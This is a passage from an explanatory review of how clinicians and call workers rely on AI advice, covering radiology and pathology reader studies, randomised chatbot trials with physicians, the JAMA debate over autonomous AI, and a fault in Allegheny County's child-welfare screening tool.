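Dratsch and colleagues falsified the output in their 2023 mammography experiment but never withheld it. All three experience groups did much worse when the suggested category was wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
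| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The table therefore does not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much the right ones raised it. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion for some share of the images, whether it is right or wrong, and judges the others herself. Then

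accuracy with right suggestions = share adopted + (1 − share adopted) × own accuracy

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − share adopted) × own accuracy

The difference between the two lines is the share of suggestions adopted, which is 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced. The accuracy of their own judgments would be 49%, 57% and 72%, respectively. By these estimates, experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions both because they adopted fewer and because they were more accurate when they relied on their own judgment. The estimates are too simple if radiologists could spot some of the wrong suggestions, or if the wrong suggestions came with harder images. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in practice would send healthy women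 for further tests.

Advice from a colleague might have had the same effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays using a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from an AI and others from an experienced radiologist.

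Radiologists showed algorithm aversion in their ratings, judging the advice worse when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Surveys of doctors' trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Diagnoses did depend on whether the advice was right. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

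Gaube and colleagues emphasise how much individuals differed, but their experiment is weak evidence that some doctors are much more susceptible to wrong advice than others, because each doctor saw wrong advice only twice. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28% neither time. Overall, the radiologists misdiagnosed about half of these cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being wrong each time, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% not at all, which is close to what happened. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong twice and 17% not at all, while the same chance of error for everyone would give about 39% and 14%.

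The images clearly differed. Physicians did much better with right advice than with wrong advice when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often overlook one. On one easier image, they did fairly well whatever the advice, and on a harder one they did poorly even with right advice. Some of the errors that followed wrong advice would probably have happened anyway, but this experiment also had no unaided readings to compare them with.

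### Comparisons with unaided reading

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%.

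The clinicians then saw predictions from standard models and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that the model used. A biased model's heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which would give an attentive reader a reason to distrust the prediction.

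| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have fully restored the clinicians' accuracy. In a 2026 experiment with radiologists, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps roughly halved how often readers followed wrong advice, so how much they help is not settled.

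Without heatmaps, the standard models raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, almost four times as much. An AI that behaved like the biased models in one case out of five, and like the standard ones otherwise, would therefore bring no net benefit, since the gain (0.8 × 2.9) and the loss (0.2 × 11.3) would both be about 2.3 points.

An AI can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Researchers at the University of Nottingham studied this using real mistakes made by a commercial product, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026. The ten readers worked in Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues' abstract on the study, *Automation bias in action*. They judged the mammograms first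 without the AI, then six weeks later with its marks, while cameras tracked their eyes.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. This is a large drop for experienced readers, and it came from the kind of error that real products make. Yet on 14 healthy cases in which the AI had marked something as suspicious, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. If they had just followed the marks, it should have fallen.

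The AI displayed a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI's marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm about it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Alternatively, readers may have become more willing to clear women in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. That change could have happened between the two rounds even without the AI, because everyone read alone first and no comparison group read alone twice.

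The readers also looked slightly less at the cancers that the AI had missed. Their gaze settled 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Sensitivity fell by 32 points, so these small changes may explain only part of the drop.

### Giving the AI too little weight

Radiologists can lose accuracy for reasons other than wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how well radiologists use AI predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that gives a probability for each abnormality. On the two broad findings in the main analysis, it was more accurate than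 78% of the radiologists.

The radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities made no significant difference on average, even though the radiologists shifted their assessments toward them. The probabilities improved assessments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

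More information could not make a perfect reasoner do worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore allowed for two mistakes in their model of how radiologists combine the AI's probability with their own opinion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and puts the chance of the abnormality at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%.

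1. The radiologist's own opinion gives odds of 1 to 1.
2. She now has to work out what the AI's figure adds. She and the AI have looked at the same shadow, so part of its figure repeats what she already knows. Say that among all the patients whom she puts at 50% and the AI at 30%, 35% have the abnormality. The AI's figure should then lower her estimate from 50% to 35%, which means multiplying her odds by 0.54.
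3. If she ignores this overlap, she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence and compares it with the 10% rate among all patients. Since 30% is well above 10%, it looks like evidence for the abnormality, and she multiplies her odds by 3.9 instead.
4. She may also give the AI's evidence less weight than her own. The model expresses this with two exponents:

final odds = (factor from the AI)^b × (own odds)^d

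A perfect reasoner would use the factor 0.54 and set both exponents to 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists ignored the overlap, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87. The radiologist in the example would multiply her odds by only 1.4 (3.9 to the power of 0.26) and end at 59%, which is 24 points too high. Without the AI, she would have been 15 points too high.

The AI does better when it is confident. If a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% and the AI puts it at 2%, she correctly lowers her estimate, but only to about 16%. If the correct estimate is 5%, the AI has helped her much less than it could have.

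Underweighting the AI would not by itself explain the harm. A radiologist who judges the AI's evidence correctly but gives it too little weight moves in the right direction and stops short, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it improves it. Ignoring the overlap can send her the wrong way. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

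| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25% | −11.1 |
| Moves her the right way, but possibly too far | 54% | +3.3 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22% | +4.3 |

These gains and losses cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares, which fits the absence of an average benefit. The result is also a reason not to simply urge radiologists to trust the AI more. If the radiologist in the example gave full weight to the factor of 3.9, she would end at 79%, even further from the correct 35%.

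Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as an exponent above 1 on the AI's advice. These radiologists had an exponent below 1, meaning they underweighted the advice. The size of this effect is less certain, because the exponent ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across three versions of the model and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI, although all of them had seen its performance figures and 50 examples of its output. The answer key was the average opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, but the main results held with several other keys.

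Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each case, given how radiologists used the AI. They found that most cases should go to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI. AI assistance also increased reading time by about 4%.

### Weighted averages and time pressure

When doctors estimate a quantity, researchers can measure the AI's influence more directly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a paper from March, did so with the same task and design as the experiment on false confirmation, in which pathology specialists estimated percentages of tumour cells alone and later with a real AI. The final estimates were close to a weighted average:

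final estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The weight of 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues call moderate anchoring, does not by itself show a bias. The AI's estimates, like the COMPAS scores, carried information, and using them reduced the specialists' average error. The weight is also below the 0.5 that suits an equally accurate and independent adviser. Specialists moved toward the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own, but less far than when it was better, which suggests they could partly tell good advice from bad.

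For half of the images, the specialists worked against a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Time pressure appears to strengthen the AI's influence, as it did for online workers in Rastogi and colleagues' study but not for chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's.

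Random variation between the two rounds could produce part of this result, as in the experiment on false confirmation. If a specialist's first estimate is badly off, her second will tend to be closer to the AI's even if she ignores the AI. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would make the AI seem more influential under time pressure. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by using other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for chance variation in each radiologist's own.

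Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether estimates fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, or 7%, specialists who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, specialists moved from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error. The 7% is a share of all assisted judgments, whereas Schemmer and colleagues' rate of over-reliance counts only cases in which a correct specialist received wrong advice from the AI, so that rate must be higher.

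There were 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were less accurate under time pressure, off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of ordinary pathology work, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Expertise and differences between radiologists

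In several of these experiments, experienced readers were harder to mislead. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each step up through four bands of professional experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern when the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable both with and without the AI, while moderately experienced readers called 18 unremarkable without it and 14 with it. Inexperienced readers changed far more. But the study had only nine readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could alter the pattern.

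Radiologists who resist wrong advice do not necessarily benefit more from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the CheXpert experiment across 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained from the AI, separately or together. A radiologist who holds to her own view will reject some right advice as well as wrong advice, and the resulting losses can offset the gains.

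The effect of the AI still varied between radiologists, from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less on a 100-point scale. Without AI, their error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After an adjustment for chance variation, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. AI can therefore help some radiologists and make others less accurate even when its average effect is near zero, but a hospital would not know in advance which ones to give it to.

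Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between radiologists' skill and how much they improved with AI when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same readings to measure both, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. Luck can produce this pattern, because a radiologist who has a bad day without the AI will look weak and will probably do better next time, with or without it. The AI's accuracy was a better predictor of improvement, since the radiologists' assessments got worse when its probabilities were further from the truth.

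### Disease rates, consequences and long use

Reader studies contain far more disease than doctors see in practice. Of the 60 mammography cases in the Nottingham study, 40 were cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to test how that mix and an AI affect radiologists. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, according to Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), who added that people are more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rarer. Readers in an experiment expect to find disease, so they may search harder than they would in a clinic, with or without AI.

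The mix of AI errors is artificial too. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham set, or 35%. Suppose that in practice it misses 20%. Among 10,000 women, 40 would have cancer and the AI would miss eight. At the sensitivities measured in the experiment, readers working alone would catch between five and six of those eight, and readers using the AI would catch about three. To make up for that loss, the AI would have to raise detection of the other 32 cancers by about eight percentage points. Readers' sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed is therefore not enough to show whether screening with the AI finds more cancers or fewer.

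No one's health depends on the answers in a reader study. Doctors might therefore take less care than usual, or follow an AI more readily because they will not have to explain a mistake to a patient or a court. Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that doctors do not take less care. Their radiologists were about as accurate as the ones who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. These results are weak evidence about the effect of legal liability, because a bonus does not reproduce it.

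Reader studies are also short. The complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey describe builds up over long periods in which a system works without trouble, so a short test with many errors may understate it. On the other hand, radiologists who use one system for years and learn how their patients fare could discover where it tends to fail. They could also lose some of their skill at reading scans without it.

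## Randomised trials of chatbots with physicians

A physician who uses a chatbot decides what to ask and gets an answer in prose that may cover the whole case, whereas image software usually gives a radiologist a mark or a probability. Since late 2023, researchers have run randomised trials that assign physicians by chance to work with or without a chatbot, or to receive good or bad advice from one. Most use written patient cases, known as vignettes.

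### A chatbot that did better alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US physicians in November and December 2023 and gave each an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so they were not in the model's training data. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, then one of the best models available, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

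For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% CI −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

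Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher. The upper end of the confidence interval for the physicians' gain is nearly half of that 18-point gap.

This would be under-reliance if GPT-4 gave the physicians good answers that they rejected. But a physician who asks a narrow question may never see the answers for which the model scored 92%. The researchers' prompt gave it the whole case and every question, whereas the physicians could ask what they liked, and 29 of the 50 had used chatbots less than once a month or not at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions among the proposed explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them. The researchers saved the physicians' conversations with GPT-4, which could show how often it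 suggested the right diagnosis to someone who then answered differently.

The scoring may also have favoured the model because it rewarded full lists of findings for and against each diagnosis. A chatbot writes these in seconds, but a physician with about nine minutes per case might cut them short. The model's 92% score comes from three runs on the same six cases, so its lead over unaided physicians is uncertain (95% CI 2 to 30 points).

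### Other tasks and trained physicians

The same model did help physicians with decisions about patient management. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that ran from November 2023 to April 2024, 92 US physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. Those given GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher than those without it. GPT-4 may be more useful for such questions than for diagnosis, or the smaller diagnosis trial may have missed a benefit of this size, which its confidence interval includes.

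*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger benefit, from a trial in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All 58 physicians who completed it had been trained in AI, including how to use language models. Those with a chatbot scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. By the same rough calculation as before, using the chatbot gave these physicians about 70% of its advantage over physicians working without it, compared with about 11% in the US trial.

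The abstract presents this as a reason to train physicians in AI. However, the physicians without a chatbot had taken the same training, so the trial measured what chatbot access adds for trained physicians. Measuring the effect of the training would have required a group of untrained physicians with a chatbot. The Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, since those without the chatbot scored far lower than their US counterparts.

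*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The researchers concluded that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on both the model's capability and how its output fits into physicians' reasoning during the consultation. The gap in the US trial also prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a redesigned way for physicians and a chatbot to work together.

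### Errors planted in the advice

In all of these trials, the chatbot gave its own answers, which were usually good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the answers are wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and NEJM AI published it in 2026. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

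Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well as the usual resources. The researchers offered half of the physicians the unchanged recommendations and, for the other half, planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

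| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, then on the cases with errors the unadjusted gap in scores was about 23 points, and the share of correct first choices fell from about 90% to 62%. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice. But the estimated loss is too high if some physicians noticed an error and then distrusted the good advice too.

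A physician would expect a good model to err in far fewer than half of cases. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score by 23 points, an AI that erred in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only about one point compared with an AI that never erred, though one of those errors could still be a serious misdiagnosis.

### What the missing group would have shown

All 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o, so the trial does not show how they would have done without it. Physicians scored 84.9% with good advice, and part of the gap between the groups may come from help that only one group got.

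In the three cases with planted errors, about 62% of first choices were correct. If physicians working alone would have got 90% of these cases right, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 28 points, and this loss is over-reliance. If they would have got only 62% right, the wrong advice had no net effect, and the whole gap between the groups is the benefit of good advice in the other group. Their accuracy without advice would probably have been somewhere between these two figures.

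The earlier Pakistani trial suggests that good advice helped a lot, since its physicians scored only 42.6% without a chatbot. But those with one scored 71.4%, well below the 84.9% in the later trial, so the cases or the kind of help must have differed. The 42.6% therefore cannot be used as the score for the no-chatbot group missing from the later trial.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations lowered performance by inducing automation bias. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, describes this bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions, and treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of more bias. But a gap appears whenever physicians use the advice at all and miss some of its errors, and it can be largest for someone who reasons perfectly. In the earlier example, a person who was right 70% of the time did best by always adopting the answer of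 an AI that was right 85% of the time, so she was wrong every time the AI was wrong.

The physicians had better means of checking than she did, because each vignette contained evidence about the patient. Following a recommendation that the evidence clearly contradicts is a mistake, however good the AI usually is. To tell whether that happened, the researchers would need to know how plainly the vignettes contradicted the planted errors, and whether the physicians compared the two. The result does show that 20 hours of training do not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It leaves open how much the training helped, since every participant had it. (Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further remedy on 72 trained physicians.)

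Zwaan, Rodman (who had also worked on the trial by Goh and colleagues) and Shimizu objected in 2026 that the trial by Qazi and colleagues had shown the ordinary effect of wrong information, which occurs equally between human colleagues. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports them, because physicians' diagnoses depended on whether the advice was right, not on whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. If the same holds for chatbots, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what Qazi and colleagues measured. But the danger to patients would be no smaller, and a faulty model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of physicians, while human colleagues tend to make different mistakes.

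Physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence against over-reliance, because a physician who accepts an occasional wrong suggestion would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

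### The argument for AI alone

If physicians fail to use much of a chatbot's good advice and follow some of its bad advice, patients might do better without a physician involved in some decisions. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, a physician who corrects it will probably make the result worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they make an exception for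 radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

Several of the authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* (2026). The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is a research fellow who works with Emanuel. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the article's central claim plausible, replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they do not settle whether the claim is true.

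Emanuel's reasoning, given in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, is that the better the AI is, the more likely a physician who overrules it is to be making an error. Suppose, for illustration, that a physician overrules 1% of an AI's right answers and corrects a third of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 850 cases out of 1,000, she corrects 50 errors and spoils eight or nine right answers. If it is right in 999 cases, she spoils about ten and has only one error left to correct. The argument depends on her continuing to overrule the AI at the same rate after it improves. She might overrule it less once she learned how rarely it errs, or only where an error would be dangerous.

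### Replies from physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected the conclusion. It had just prepared a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgment and for the use of AI. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Whyte wrote on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine is not a collection of tasks. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reported on October 1 that the AMA and five specialty societies had objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions.

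Whyte's remark about tasks does not address the narrower claim that physicians make some of those tasks go worse, but another of his objections bears on it. According to a Chinese account of WIRED's reporting, IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), Whyte said that some of the studies in the article were only simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion. His example was a February 2026 study in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

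Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered the point about that study in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a post by a physician whose book their article criticises. They wrote that the participants had to describe somebody else's case to the chatbot and left out important details that a real patient would have supplied. They also cited a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned the patients online and made better treatment recommendations than the physicians, although the physicians could see them. This study is more realistic than a vignette, but it is weaker evidence about physicians' corrections because it does not show that they read the recommendations before deciding.

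Robert Wachter agrees that AI often outperforms physicians when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that physicians may then get in the way. In practice, much of a physician's work is finding out which facts are true and relevant. Goh and colleagues make the same point about their trial, in which clinicians had selected and summarised the information beforehand. A physician reading a vignette cannot discover, as she might at the bedside, that a recorded symptom is wrong or that the patient has stopped taking a drug.

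Better answers may not lead to better health either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A decision-support system based on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care, and attributes the shortage of tests to unresolved questions about regulation, liability and payment.

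### The reviews behind the argument

The JAMA article bases its claim that physicians worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them on two reviews. One of them, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found this pattern on average across many kinds of task. But Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) puts the number of medical experiments among them at only 20 or more, and all 106 predate the chatbot trials described here.

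The second is *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The JAMA article quotes its finding that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This finding is too weak for the article's argument, because the teams may have done as well as the AI. The review also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially when they look at the case and the AI's output together, so how much physicians add depends partly on how they work with the AI.

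To explain why physicians make poor use of good advice, the authors cite algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject. That figure is a share of studies, so it does not show how often physicians reject good advice or how much accuracy they lose. Algorithm aversion also does not fit easily with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, whose physicians seem to have accepted the advice too readily.

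A third review, described by Osaka Metropolitan University, covered 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 and found that generative AI gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. The paper dismisses this review because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to doubt that the result applies to current models, but the 106 experiments the paper relies on used systems that were mostly older still. Better models make AI alone more likely to outperform physicians alone, but how much physicians would then improve or worsen the results depends on how they respond to those models.

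Much of the article's other evidence concerns only the first of these questions. For example, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians working without o3 did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues and the one in Pakistan, the chatbot alone scored higher than physicians who used it. But those physicians consulted the chatbot while working out their own answers. None of them were reviewing an AI's finished answer and correcting it where necessary, which is the job the JAMA article wants to abolish.

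Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses that clinicians and language models had made separately, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. Because a formula combined the diagnoses, no physician could ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The result suggests that the physicians contributed information the models lacked in those cases, and that the losses in other trials came at least partly from how physicians used the AI.

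### Telling automation bias from reasonable trust

A trial could separate these explanations by having physicians judge the same cases under five conditions:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No AI | Shows how well the physicians do alone |
| Right advice from an AI | Shows the benefit of good advice, compared with no AI |
| Wrong advice from an AI | Shows the harm of bad advice, compared with no AI |
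| The same wrong advice, attributed to a colleague | Shows whether the harm is greater when the advice comes from a machine |
| The same wrong advice from an AI that is less accurate overall, with both accuracies truthfully stated | Shows whether physicians trust an AI less when they know it errs more often |

Suppose physicians are right in 70% of cases alone, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. A trial like that of Qazi and colleagues would measure only the 35-point gap between the last two figures. Adding a group without advice would show that 20 of those points are benefit from good advice and 15 are harm from bad advice. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, physicians who use it this way will be right in 86.5% of cases, so trusting it helps them overall even though it sometimes misleads them. If it is right only half the time, they will be right in 72.5% of cases, which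 is only slightly better than working alone.

Physicians should trust an AI less when they learn that it is less accurate. If they follow its wrong advice just as often, they are not taking its accuracy into account. Researchers could also check whether physicians use the AI's output in place of the evidence, by putting each test result behind a button and recording which ones they open before they accept the advice.

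Testing five conditions would require more judgments than 44 physicians can make on six vignettes each. But each physician can judge some cases alone and others with advice, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Only the AI's stated accuracy would have to differ between groups, because a physician who has been told that an AI is right nine times out of ten cannot then judge its advice as if she had not been told.

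## Observation of AI systems in everyday use

In everyday work, people usually see the AI's advice in every case, and nobody records what they would have decided without it. An agency's records can therefore show how often its staff agreed with an algorithm, but not how much they relied on it. These records still have advantages over experiments, because the decisions affect real people and the AI's errors are real rather than planted by researchers.

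The records often lack outcomes as well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses this as the selective labels problem, in which an outcome becomes known only if somebody makes a certain decision. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Suppose a judge overrides an algorithm 100 times, detaining 60 people it recommended releasing and releasing 40 it recommended detaining. Researchers can check the results of only the 40 releases.

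To measure reliance, researchers look for situations where people received different advice on similar cases. This can happen because a software fault produces wrong scores or because an organisation introduces a system in stages.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a pair of statistical models that use public records on welfare, criminal justice and health. One model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home, and the other estimates the chance of another report. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, which is the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation,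 and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the models' inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

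The workers took the tool's scores into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they shifted toward families with high scores. Among families whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They did not follow it blindly either. They investigated 66% of all the families labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good. When social workers visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, they investigated these families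 about as often as families who had correctly received the same score.

A worker could have contributed to these results without noticing an error. She had heard the call and could look up the records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. If she formed her own opinion and gave the score some weight, she would investigate more often when the records looked worse than the score. The results show that workers had useful information of their own and continued to use it.

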